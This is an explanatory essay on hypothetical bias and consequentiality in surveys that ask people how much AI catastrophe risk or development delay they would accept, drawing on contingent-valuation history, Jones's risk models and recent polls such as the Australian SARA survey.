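# Hypothetical bias and consequentiality in survey questions about accepting AI catastrophe risk

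## Survey answers, real choices and the gap between them

Hypothetical bias is the difference between the answer people give when nothing is at stake and the choice they make when the stakes are real. Economists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in surveys that put a money value on things nobody sells, such as a clean river or the survival of a species. The same problem now affects surveys about AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused by advanced AI that kills a very large number of people or ends humanity. Researchers have begun asking the public how much risk of such an event they would accept in return for faster growth, cures or longer lives, and how much of those benefits they would give up to reduce the risk.

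In a survey of 933 Australians, 80% of respondents said they would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). A respondent who says yes may mean that AI worries her, or that caution sounds sensible. She may also mean that she would vote for the delay on a real ballot, knowing that the benefits of advanced AI, perhaps including a drug she will need, would reach her ten years late. Economists who value public goods by survey treat a yes as true only in this last sense, meaning that the respondent would choose the same way if the choice took effect and she bore its cost. No electorate has faced that choice, so there is no real vote to compare with the survey answers.

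### Stated and revealed preference

Economists infer revealed preferences from choices people actually made and bore the cost of. Someone who buys a smoke detector shows roughly what a small cut in the risk of dying in a fire is worth to them. That example comes from *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which needs such values when it weighs new regulations. Economists infer stated preferences from what people say in a survey they would choose.

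For many things people care about, there are no revealed preferences. A person who will never see the coast of Alaska may still want it to stay intact, but nothing they buy shows this. Economists call the value such a person places on the coast passive-use value. They estimate it with contingent valuation, a survey method in which researchers describe a change in a public good and ask what people would pay, accept or vote for. For example, an interviewer might describe a programme that makes oil spills less likely and explain what damage it would prevent. The interviewer may then ask respondents to state the most they would pay, say yes or no to several prices, or vote on the programme at one stated cost.

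Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get an improvement or avoid a harm. Willingness to accept is the least they would take as compensation for bearing a harm or a risk. The two can differ, if only because income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand. The payment vehicle is the way the cost reaches the respondent, such as a tax or higher prices in an environmental survey.

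The delay question is a willingness-to-pay question with an unusual payment vehicle, years of waiting instead of money. Asking what risk of catastrophe someone would tolerate in return for a cure for cancer reverses the usual willingness-to-accept question, because the researcher fixes the compensation and the respondent states the risk.

### Two ways to measure the bias

Where a real choice exists, experimenters make the same offer to two similar groups, hypothetically to one and for real to the other, and compare the results. Suppose 300 people say they would give an average of $30 to protect a wetland, and 300 similar people who have to hand over the money give an average of $12. The ratio of hypothetical to real willingness to pay is 30/12, or 2.5. A ratio of 1 means no bias. Across the 159 comparisons that *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* pools from 50 papers, hypothetical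 willingness to pay averages about three times the real figure.

When the question is a vote, the natural measure of the bias is the difference in yes-shares. If 60% of one group say they would vote for the wetland at a cost of $20, and 42% of the other group vote for it when the vote commits them to paying, the bias is 18 percentage points. This number depends on the price the experimenter picked. Nearly everybody in both groups says yes at one cent and no at $5,000, so the gap shrinks towards zero at either extreme even though people are answering no more honestly.

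Averages also don't show where the bias comes from. If half of the hypothetical group promise $20 each and a quarter of the real group give $20 each, the averages are $10 and $5, a ratio of 2, but all of the bias comes from how many people say yes. Duffield and Patterson found something close to this in 1991 when they asked people to help keep water flowing in two Montana rivers. More people offered money when the offer was hypothetical, but the amounts they offered were similar.

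Only the yes-share measure applies to the delay question, since respondents never name an amount. It would take a bias of 30 points to turn the Australians' 80% into a tie, so even a fairly large bias would leave a majority in favor of the delay. Estimates of how long a delay or how much risk people would accept are more sensitive to bias. Overstatement would make people look too cautious on both kinds of AI question, whether they overstate what they would pay for safety or the compensation they would need to accept a risk.

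### The Exxon Valdez and the NOAA panel

*Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) traces contingent valuation to a 1947 proposal and its first application to 1963. Many economists distrusted the method. In 1965 one of them, Scott, wrote, "Ask a hypothetical question and you will get a hypothetical response." Bishop and Heberlein tested this in 1979 by comparing what hunters said they would take for a goose-hunting permit with their responses to real cash offers. The stated figure was about 60% too high.

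In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska. The same year a federal appeals court ruled, in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*, that public trustees could recover lost passive-use values from polluters if they could measure those values reliably. Only surveys can measure them, so survey answers now mattered to very large damage claims. The State of Alaska commissioned a contingent valuation study in which respondents voted on a programme to reduce the risk of another spill. Consultants to Exxon compiled evidence that the method could not measure these values reliably. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write rules for assessing such damage. NOAA appointed a panel of five economists and a survey researcher, chaired by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to judge whether the method was reliable enough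 to use.

*Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) gave a qualified yes. Its best-known recommendation is to pose the question as a referendum, asking respondents whether they would pay a stated amount in tax for a programme, yes or no. The panel argued that people rarely put a dollar value on a public good in daily life, so trivial details of the wording can change any figure they name, and they can name a huge sum to make a point without having to pay it. Ballots on school bonds, by contrast, are familiar, and the panel saw no strategic reason to answer a referendum question untruthfully, though later theorists have said this holds only under certain conditions. The panel also recommended asking about willingness to pay even where compensation was the correct concept, because it expected respondents to exaggerate the compensation they needed.

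The panel was "persuaded that hypothetical markets tend to overstate willingness to pay," and it saw no mechanical way to correct the answers afterwards. It still judged that a careful study could be "the starting point of a judicial process," one piece of evidence that each side would then attack or defend. It put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. Critics of contingent valuation thought the panel was too generous, particularly because some respondents had offered as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

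After reviewing more than two decades of later research, Johnston and colleagues kept the panel's recommendation to use an advisory referendum. In this format, people vote yes or no on one proposal at a stated cost, and the result informs a decision-maker without binding them. Johnston and colleagues note that researchers never widely adopted the panel's advice to interview people in person.

### Why anyone wants a number for accepted AI risk

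In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much AI risk a society should accept, without surveying anyone. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year people run it, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. His calculation depends on the value of a year of life. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Spread over the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

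If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, a 1% chance of losing it costs 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so society should run the AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop once it is worth ten years' consumption, because the cost then equals the gain. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost is 12% from the outset, so they should never start.

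Society stops running the AI sooner if extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. With γ = 1, society runs the AI for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. With γ = 2, it stops after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated chance of extinction is 4%.

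Jones also calculates the largest one-time extinction risk worth taking to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. In one version, AI only raises growth. In the other, it also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Largest acceptable risk, growth only | Largest acceptable risk, growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
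| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Every cell uses the same value of life, and the answers range from 2% to 57%. Longer lives matter so much because they directly offset the risk of death, while extra money is worth less and less to people who already have plenty.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the same $10 million to calculate how much safety spending is justified. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to one person (1% × $10 million), compared with US output per person of about $85,000 a year. The amount can exceed a year's income because it protects all the years a person has left. Jones spreads it over the 10 to 20 years in which the risk might materialise, which gives 5–10% of income a year, and then reduces it because safety spending may not work well. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a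 year is still justified.

The $10 million adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in risk, and isn't the price of any particular person's life. In EPA's example, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, the group pays $10 million and can expect one fewer death. EPA's central figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses a higher figure, $14.2 million for 2025 in the current table of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which would raise Jones's $100,000 to $142,000. Of the 26 studies behind EPA's figure, 21 looked at the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs and five were stated-preference studies, so surveys already play a small part in it.

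Human extinction is a far larger risk than the ones workers face in those jobs. EPA's regulations typically change a person's risk by 1 in 1,000 a year at most, and Jones scales up to risks of 1 in 100 and beyond. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though he grants that many people would disagree and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. Researchers could instead ask people about the trade directly in a survey, without assuming a value of γ or scaling up from hazard pay. Respondents could then treat extinction as a special case if they think it is one. But their answers would be hypothetical, while most of the evidence behind the $10 million comes from choices people lived with.

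### Other reasons an answer can mislead

A survey answer can be wrong without hypothetical bias. If people would make the same error in a real vote, hypothetical bias is probably not the cause. Some experiments separate the two by randomly assigning people to a real or a hypothetical version of the same choice. Both groups should contain about as many people who misread the question, so any difference between their answers should come from the stakes. The separation is imperfect because people may also read more carefully when real money is involved.

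Small probabilities are hard to grasp. The delay question offers a fall in risk from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, but a respondent who notices only that the risk gets smaller would also have said yes to a fall from 1 in 20 to 1 in 25. She would make the same mistake in a real vote.

Other respondents understand the numbers but don't believe them. Arrow and colleagues warned that people who replace the survey's facts with their own rules of thumb are in effect answering a different question. There is no agreed figure for the risk of AI catastrophe. Noetel cites expert forecasters who put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 12%, and AI researchers and company heads whose estimates run from 2% to 25%. Someone who privately thinks the risk is 0.5%, and that the delay would still remove nine-tenths of it, is voting on a reduction of 0.45 percentage points rather than the 4.5 stated in the question.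 A no vote from this person may be sincere but is little evidence of how they would vote if they believed the 5%.

Bias can also come from who answers. By the panel's estimate, a random sample of 1,000 people measures the yes-share to within about three points either way, but only if the people who respond resemble those who don't. The panel distrusted postal surveys partly because recipients can read the questions first, and those who care most about the subject are the most likely to reply. If people already alarmed by AI are more likely to finish a questionnaire about it, the yes-share will be too high even if every respondent would vote as they said.

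## What surveys have asked about accepting AI catastrophe risk

Most polls about AI ask how people feel about the technology without mentioning anything they would have to give up. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, most US adults said AI is developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. People who want AI to slow down a little and people who would give up ten years of new medicines to slow it would both answer "too fast". A smaller set of surveys includes a trade-off, such as accepting a delay, slower progress or the loss of a lead to China.

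### A doubt about the 2024 Australian survey

The most explicit trade-offs come from the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which researchers at the University of Queensland ran in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 they surveyed 1,141 Australian adults online, set quotas for gender, age and state, and adjusted the results to match the census. They asked mainly about worries and priorities. Eight in ten respondents agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, and about a third thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Yet more respondents supported AI development (four in ten) than opposed it (three in ten).

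One reader of these results worried that the survey had "led people to express more concern than they feel," and was confused that people who leaned towards developing AI wanted such strict control of it. One of the researchers replied that people may like technology and still want the government to keep them safe, much as Australians support both buying nuclear submarines and banning nuclear weapons. He did not know whether the answers would have changed if the survey had emphasized the trade-offs more, for instance by telling respondents what they would lose if the government put risk first, and he asked for suggestions on how to do it better.

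In the same exchange he doubted that most people, himself included, are good at judging probabilities between 0.001% and 10%. The probabilities in the 2025 trade-offs (5%, 0.5% and 1%) are all in that range.

### The trade-offs in the 2025 survey

The 2025 round went some way towards naming what people would lose. Its technical report dates from 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Besides the ten-year delay, Noetel describes three results that bear on accepted risk:

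- 94% of respondents expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- A majority supported even a fifty-year delay.
- Half would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living twenty years longer.

Noetel does not say how many deaths count as a catastrophe. The dangers he mentions are biological weapons, nuclear strikes and threats nobody has thought of yet.

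The refusal of a 1% risk is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring a maximum acceptable risk, and it implies a typical limit of about 1%. That is very low given what the question offers. Suppose a 40-year-old expects to live another 40 years and would certainly die in the catastrophe. Accepting gives her a 99% chance of living 60 more years, which raises her expected remaining life from 40 years to 59.4. The offer also includes a solution to climate change. The lowest limits in Jones's calculations are higher, at 26.5% if AI halves the death rate and 1.9% for growth alone.

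People can have sincere reasons to refuse. A catastrophe would kill their children as well as themselves, and many would also count the loss of all later generations. They may also doubt the offer, since only 23% of the same respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. But respondents didn't actually lose twenty years of life by saying no, and they may not have thought for long about what those years would be worth.

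If 94% wanted aviation-level safety and half did not rule out a 1% risk of catastrophe, then at least 44% of the sample did both, which makes the aviation result harder to interpret. Noetel gives the risk of dying on a commercial flight as 1 in 30 million, so a 1% chance of death is equivalent to the risk of 300,000 flights. The two answers need not contradict each other, because the gamble comes with a large reward and the aviation question, as Noetel describes it, offers none. But they do suggest that many people would relax the aviation standard in exchange for a cure or a longer life.

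Noetel compares the 94% with expert forecasts and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. Commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year, so 4,000 times as many would be 600,000. That figure makes sense only as an average that spreads a small chance of an enormous disaster over the years in which it might happen. Respondents who asked for aviation-level safety may have been thinking of something else, such as inspections and licences.

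The delay question has the opposite gap. Noetel describes the length of the wait and the cut in risk, but not what people would be waiting for. Suppose the 40-year-old believes that advanced AI would give her the twenty extra years from the other question. Without a delay, she has a 95% chance of 60 more years, or 57 years on average. With a ten-year delay, she has a 99.5% chance of those 60 years, or 59.7 on average, provided the treatments still work for her at 50. The ten-year delay is therefore better for her even if she cares only about herself. After a fifty-year delay she would be 90 and would probably get nothing from AI, leaving her with her original 40 years.

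An 80-year-old might not survive even a ten-year wait, so the 80% support for it is roughly what one would expect if younger people understood the question and older people were thinking partly of their grandchildren. Majority support for a fifty-year wait is harder to explain by self-interest. Some supporters may expect little benefit from AI, some may care more about later generations than about themselves, and some may not have thought about the benefits.

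Several other SARA questions forced a choice without attaching any consequence to it. When asked whether the government should prioritize managing risks or driving innovation, 72% chose managing risks. When asked whether too little or too much regulation worried them more, 74% said too little and 26% said too much. These answers show which way people lean, but the 72% could include both people who would give up a great deal of innovation and people who would give up almost none.

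### Pausing, slowing and continuing

American pollsters asked about stopping or slowing AI several times in September 2026, during a public argument over whether to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the leading US companies to cooperate in slowing development, and a researcher had left Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

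On 13–15 September the London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% said that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The remaining 21% chose neither. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% backed a pause, compared with 44% of Donald Trump's voters. Landymore reports that 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters wanted developers to continue.

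The question mentions that stopping would mean giving up benefits, but respondents have to imagine how large those benefits are. The pause option also includes the claim that AI is already good enough, which makes the loss look smaller. Someone waiting for a treatment that does not yet exist might disagree with that claim.

In the same poll, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These groups total 63%, but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of the sample saw a moderate or greater risk and did not choose to pause. Some of them may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, while others may have doubted that a pause would work or used "moderate risk" for something they do not take very seriously. About half of respondents thought AI leaders' warnings were sincere, and 26% thought they were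 marketing.

The pollster gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, which covers only sampling error. If people would vote differently on a pause that was really going to happen, the poll's actual error could be many times larger.

Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave Americans four options for what AI companies should do. Of those surveyed, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, 47% wanted them to slow down, and 23% chose another option or gave no opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, based on a poll published on 18 September.

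The share of Americans who wanted development to stop was 48% when the alternative was to continue and 30% when people could also choose to slow down. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that much in two weeks, so most of the difference probably comes from the options. In the Politico question, a person who wants more caution but no halt has to choose between stopping and continuing. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed US adults the year before. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These figures add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of the sample must have supported both. Someone could consistently support both if slow development follows the pause, but the overlap also suggests that many people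 were agreeing with whatever sounded careful.

Quinnipiac also asked whether AI developers should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", to which 86% said yes and 9% said no. The final clause makes this a trade-off question but doesn't specify the length of the delay. Respondents who would accept a few months' delay, those who would accept twenty years, and those who doubt the standards would slow anything would all say yes. The 86% is therefore very good evidence that people like safety standards but weak evidence of how much delay they would accept to get them.

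The same poll found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A question about accepting "AI catastrophe risk" would need to specify which of these it covers, because the two groups may be thinking of different events and ways to prevent them.

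### Falling behind other countries

Politicians who oppose strict AI rules often argue that such rules would give China the lead. Several pollsters have included this argument in their questions. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question said that the United States might lose its lead to China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters, published in December 2025, in which eight in ten favored developing AI carefully to manage the risks and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

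The two Fox options state only goals. The careful option does not mention that other countries might get ahead, and the rapid option does not mention the risks. Change Research stated the drawback of its cautious option, which makes its question a harder test of support for caution, and still found a majority for stricter rules.

Losing a lead to China would harm the country, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it would affect their own wages, their safety or anything they would notice. In Gallup polling, 79% of Americans said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, yet Americans still preferred to keep rules for safety and security even if AI developed more slowly. Both answers can be sincere if people think the US can slow down without losing its place. Only 22% thought the country was falling behind, while 34% thought it was keeping pace,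 12% thought it was moving ahead and 32% were unsure. If most respondents did not expect to fall behind, they may not have taken a question about slower development to be about losing the race.

A pause in one country would reduce the risk much less if others carried on, but SARA's respondents could assume that the delay would cut the risk to 0.5%. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 US registered voters on 15–18 May, 51% favored coordinating with other countries and 49% favored acting independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

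Some polls that policymakers may cite don't mention what people would have to give up for safety. The AI Policy Institute, which says it polls to inform policymakers, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that majorities in both parties prefer mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Respondents might feel differently about an off switch that made the systems less useful, or that the government could use to shut down a service they relied on. The result on state laws is easier to act on because it concerns proposals that have come before Congress. In the same poll, 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, while 70% would let them keep some authority.

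### A global vote on utopia or extinction

One web poll is more explicit than any of these surveys about how answers would become a decision. It asks people to imagine that experts know how to build superintelligence and will do so only if a majority votes yes in a worldwide vote. If they build it, there is a 90% chance that all diseases disappear, people live as long as they like and everyone becomes richer than the richest person alive today, and a 10% chance that every human dies.

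The setup avoids several uncertainties in the SARA questions. The probabilities are fixed, and the experts are confident in them. The benefits are explicit, so respondents know what they would give up by voting no. The catastrophe is extinction, so they don't have to guess how many deaths to imagine. They also know that their vote counts only towards a majority. By Jones's reasoning, the answer should probably be yes, since 10% is well below his limits for an AI that halves the death rate, and in this scenario people could live as long as they like.

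But there is no such vote, and everyone who answers knows it. The page also quotes AI researchers and company heads who put the risk at around 10% to 25%, under a heading that says the question is not purely hypothetical. The quotations and heading may make people take the danger more seriously, but they don't make people's votes affect any decision. Respondents are also self-selected, so the tally would be a poor guide to public opinion even if everyone answered honestly.

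### What the questions leave out

The table lists the features that would make a question resemble a real choice. A dash marks a feature missing from the question as the pollster or newspaper reports it. The costs listed are those of choosing the cautious answer.

| Question | Cost to the respondent | Payment vehicle | Decision rule | Influence on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noetel: delay advanced AI | Ten or fifty years' wait | Delay | – | – |
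| Noetel: refuse a 1% risk | Twenty years of life and a solution to climate change | Benefits forgone | – | – |
| Noetel: aviation-level safety | – | – | – | – |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: safety standards | Slower AI, no amount | Delay | – | – |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: stop or slow down | – | – | – | – |
| The Express Tribune: pause or continue | "Significant" benefits, no amount | Benefits forgone | – | – |
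| CBS News: slow or stop | – | – | – | – |
| Gallup: keep safety rules | Slower AI, no amount | Delay | – | – |
| Swartz: stricter regulation | Only a national one, the lead over China | – | – | – |
| Balara: careful or rapid development | – | – | – | – |
| AI Policy Institute: off switch | – | – | – | – |
| Future of Life Institute: pause until proven safe | – | – | – | – |
| Labow: pace of development | – | – | – | – |
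| Web poll: build superintelligence | A 90% chance of utopia | Benefits forgone | Majority of a global vote | Imaginary |

None of these questions involves paying money, although a tax to fund AI safety would be the easiest sacrifice to describe and to compare with Jones's estimates. Most questions that mention a sacrifice don't state its size. Among questions put to a recruited sample, only the SARA delay and the SARA gamble let respondents work out roughly what they would give up by choosing caution. Even then, respondents have to guess the benefits in the delay question and the kind of catastrophe they would be risking in the gamble.

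None of the sample surveys in the table includes a decision rule. Respondents who back a ten-year delay do not learn whether it would require 51% support or 80%, who would enforce it, or whether anyone would act on their answers. Economists who design surveys about public goods consider this a serious omission, because people who think their answers change nothing have little reason to work out what they would really choose.

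In the Future of Life Institute's survey, a majority of adults expected superhuman AI to arrive whatever its dangers. Respondents most wanted scientists and government regulators to decide the matter, and technology companies came fourth. A person who holds both views can support a pause to express a preference without considering how long she would be willing to wait.

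## Theory: when a respondent has reason to answer truthfully

Whether a respondent has reason to work out what she would really choose depends on what effect she thinks her answer will have. Some economists dismissed surveys because the answers have no consequences, while others feared that people would lie if their answers did have consequences. Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals" about how much she wants a public good. In 2007 Richard Carson and Theodore Groves published a theory that deals with both objections. They treat a survey answer as an act that may change what a government or company does, work out which answer would leave the respondent best off, and find that with some question formats it is the truthful one.

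They had developed the argument with Mark Machina in a draft printed in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), the proceedings of an EPA-sponsored workshop. Economists can predict an answer, they argue, only if the respondent thinks it might influence a decision and cares how that decision turns out. This condition is called consequentiality. A non-smoker may not care whether a new low-nicotine cigarette is sold, so a question about it has no consequences for him. Taxes make the condition easier to meet, since someone with no interest in a wetland still cares whether he has to pay $20 for it.

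Consequentiality gives the respondent a reason to take the question seriously. She has a reason to answer truthfully only if the question format is also incentive compatible, meaning that a truthful answer serves her interests best.

### What a yes is worth

Take a vote on a programme to protect a wetland, at a cost of $20 in tax. The respondent thinks the government will adopt the programme with probability q0 if she votes no and q1 if she votes yes. Let U1 be her utility, or how well off she considers herself, with the programme in place and the tax paid. Let U0 be her utility if nothing changes. Voting yes gives her an expected utility of q1 × U1 + (1 − q1) × U0, and voting no gives her q0 × U1 + (1 − q0) × U0. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

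gain from voting yes = (q1 − q0) × (U1 − U0).

The first bracket is her influence and the second is her stake. If she has any positive influence, the gain has the same sign as her stake, so she should vote yes if she prefers the programme at that cost and no if she doesn't.

Suppose she thinks voting yes would raise the chance of adoption from 50% to 50.1%. If the wetland is worth $30 to her, the programme would leave her $10 better off after the $20 tax, so voting yes is worth 0.001 × $10, or one cent. If the wetland is worth only $12 to her, the programme would leave her $8 worse off, so voting yes costs her 0.8 cents. With a tenth of the influence, both amounts would be a tenth as large, but her best vote in each case would be the same.

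She doesn't have to be selfish, because her utility can include concern for birds or for her grandchildren. She also doesn't have to weigh probabilities in exactly this way, since *Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2014) derives the result for a single vote without assuming expected utility. She only needs to want a better chance of getting the outcome she prefers.

Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, give a formal proof that truth is the best answer to a single yes-or-no question, whatever other people answer, if four conditions hold:

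- The respondent cares about the outcome.
- The authority can make people pay.
- The vote concerns one proposal, and the authority will either adopt exactly that proposal or change nothing.
- More yes votes never lower the chance of adoption, and at least sometimes raise it.

The Australian question about a ten-year delay meets these conditions better than one might expect. Most people care whether a catastrophe happens. Nobody can opt out of a national delay, so its burden is as compulsory as a tax. The last condition is doubtful because respondents do not learn who will act on the result. An Australian may also reason that her government cannot delay the leading AI developers, which are in the United States and China. Carson, Groves and Machina's signs that respondents will see a question as inconsequential include asking people whom a decision-maker would have little reason to consult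 and giving few details of how the policy would work. The delay question arguably shows both.

A respondent's reason to answer truthfully depends on whether she believes these conditions hold, even if she is mistaken. The two most important beliefs are policy consequentiality, the belief that the survey may influence the decision, and payment consequentiality, the belief that she will bear the stated cost if the policy goes ahead. Someone who expects to get new medicines from abroad during a delay may hold the first belief without the second, and can then vote for the delay without counting the loss of those medicines against it.

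People who doubt the terms of an offer vote on the terms they expect. In a Californian survey described in the 2000 draft, respondents were willing to pay less for the programme if they thought the one-time tax would return in later years or the plan would not fully work.

Uncertainty about the cost also matters. A respondent who dislikes risk might accept a delay of exactly ten years but reject one that could last anywhere from five to fifteen years, with the same average. When the cost is compulsory, more uncertainty can turn yes votes into no votes but not the reverse. The effect would be the opposite if she could decide after learning the cost, as a shopper can.

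### From a binding ballot to a survey

Political theorists have long known that voters have no reason to misreport their preferences in a binding referendum on a single issue. *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* (Carson, Groves and colleagues, 2004) extends this reasoning to surveys by relaxing one feature of the referendum at a time.

They first make the vote advisory, with officials more likely to act if the proposal passes. Next, they replace the majority threshold with any decision rule (a way of turning answers into a decision) under which more support makes adoption more likely. They then let officials ignore the result some of the time. Finally, they poll a random sample instead of the whole population. Each change may shrink the respondent's influence, but none makes it zero or negative. If her influence in a binding vote is 1 in 1,000 and officials consult the result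 only one time in ten, her influence falls to 1 in 10,000, but she still does best by answering truthfully.

Vossler and colleagues show that a respondent who is unsure of the decision rule still does best by answering truthfully, as long as every rule she considers possible meets the conditions and at least one gives her some influence. For example, this covers a respondent who thinks a ministry will probably ignore the survey but might count the yes answers.

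The argument fails only when the respondent's chance of influencing the decision is exactly zero. Her vote then makes no difference to her, whatever she thinks of the programme, so every answer is equally good. Economists call this a knife-edge result, because in the theory even a one-in-a-million chance of influence makes the truth strictly better than a lie. People with no influence may well tell the truth out of habit, as many survey researchers assume, but Carson, Groves and Machina point out that economic theory neither supports nor contradicts this.

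In a later commentary, *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2011) conclude that much of the evidence for hypothetical bias is irrelevant. They argue that experiments comparing paid choices with purely hypothetical ones show how people answer when their answers have no influence, which reveals nothing about surveys that might influence a decision. They think most surveys might, since it is implausible that anyone would pay for a survey that a government was certain to ignore. That assumption is reasonable for a water authority surveying its own customers. It is less convincing for a news outlet's poll on pausing AI, where the sponsor may only want a story, and it fails for the web poll about an imaginary global vote.

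A respondent will also believe her vote cannot matter if a simple majority decides the outcome and she is certain that most people have already made up their minds one way. Someone who has read that 80% of Australians support a delay might believe this. The problem arises only if the respondent is completely certain, and it disappears under a rule where each additional yes slightly raises the chance of adoption.

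A respondent can also have reason to answer untruthfully when the answer affects another decision. In many parts of the United States, a school board whose funding proposal loses a referendum can only follow it with a smaller one. A voter may prefer the proposed budget to no increase but like a smaller increase best, so she has reason to vote no and wait for the smaller proposal. Similarly, someone who would accept a ten-year delay in AI might vote against it in the hope of being offered a five-year delay.

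The distortion can also run in the other direction. A respondent who does not want a delay might vote for one because a high yes-share could frighten companies into spending more on safety. Carson, Groves and their co-authors show that if everyone wants such a side benefit, and yes votes make it more likely, the yes-share will be too high. It falls towards the true figure as the vote becomes more likely to be binding.

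### Why other question formats fail

A yes-or-no vote reveals little. If a respondent votes for a ten-year delay, the researcher learns only that her limit is at least ten years. Researchers usually deal with this by asking random groups about different costs, which takes large samples. Asking people for their limit, or offering each person several options, would need fewer respondents, but a general theorem implies that these formats can give people reason to answer untruthfully.

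Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about rules that turn people's reported preferences into a single outcome. *A Qualitative Vickrey Auction*, by Harrenstein, Máhr and de Weerdt, summarises the theorem: when there are three or more alternatives, only dictatorial rules, under which one person always gets her way, are immune to manipulation. Any other rule that could select any of the alternatives will sometimes reward somebody for misreporting her preferences. The theorem assumes that people might rank the alternatives in any order, so economists can avoid its conclusion by restricting preferences. Some auctions, for example, are truthful on the assumption that every bidder values the outcomes in money.

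For surveys, this means that no format with more than two possible answers is incentive compatible for every respondent, and a two-option question is not necessarily so either. The table gives the best answer for a respondent who cares only about results.

| Format | Best answer | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no vote, compulsory cost | The truth | None |
| Yes-or-no question about a donation or a new product | Yes, if she might want it | Too many yeses |
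| Choice among three or more policies | Often her favorite of the two front-runners | Depends on what she expects others to choose |
| Open-ended amount | Zero, if the cost exceeds what it is worth to her | Many zeros |
| A second price after the first | More often no | Willingness to pay too low |
| A series of votes | Depends on how she thinks the authority will combine them | Either direction |

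A question about a voluntary payment doesn't give the respondent reason to answer truthfully, because she can back out later. Suppose a charity asks whether she would give $20 if it started a fund for a wetland. Saying yes helps to get the fund started and commits her to nothing. Once the fund exists, she can keep her money and hope that others give enough. The survey therefore overstates what people are willing to pay, and the donations that follow understate it. Carson and Groves question measuring bias as the gap between the two figures, since neither is the true value.

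Questions about new products create the same incentive to say yes. A person who might someday want an AI model that an independent body had tested for safety has reason to tell the company that she would pay $5 a month extra for it. The company is then more likely to offer it, and she can decide later whether to buy it. If a product is already on sale, she has reason to understate what she would pay, in the hope of keeping the price down. She can still have reason to choose truthfully between two versions of a product she uses if only one will be available. For example, a bar might ask its customers whether to replace its only draft beer, a domestic brand at $1, with an import at $2.

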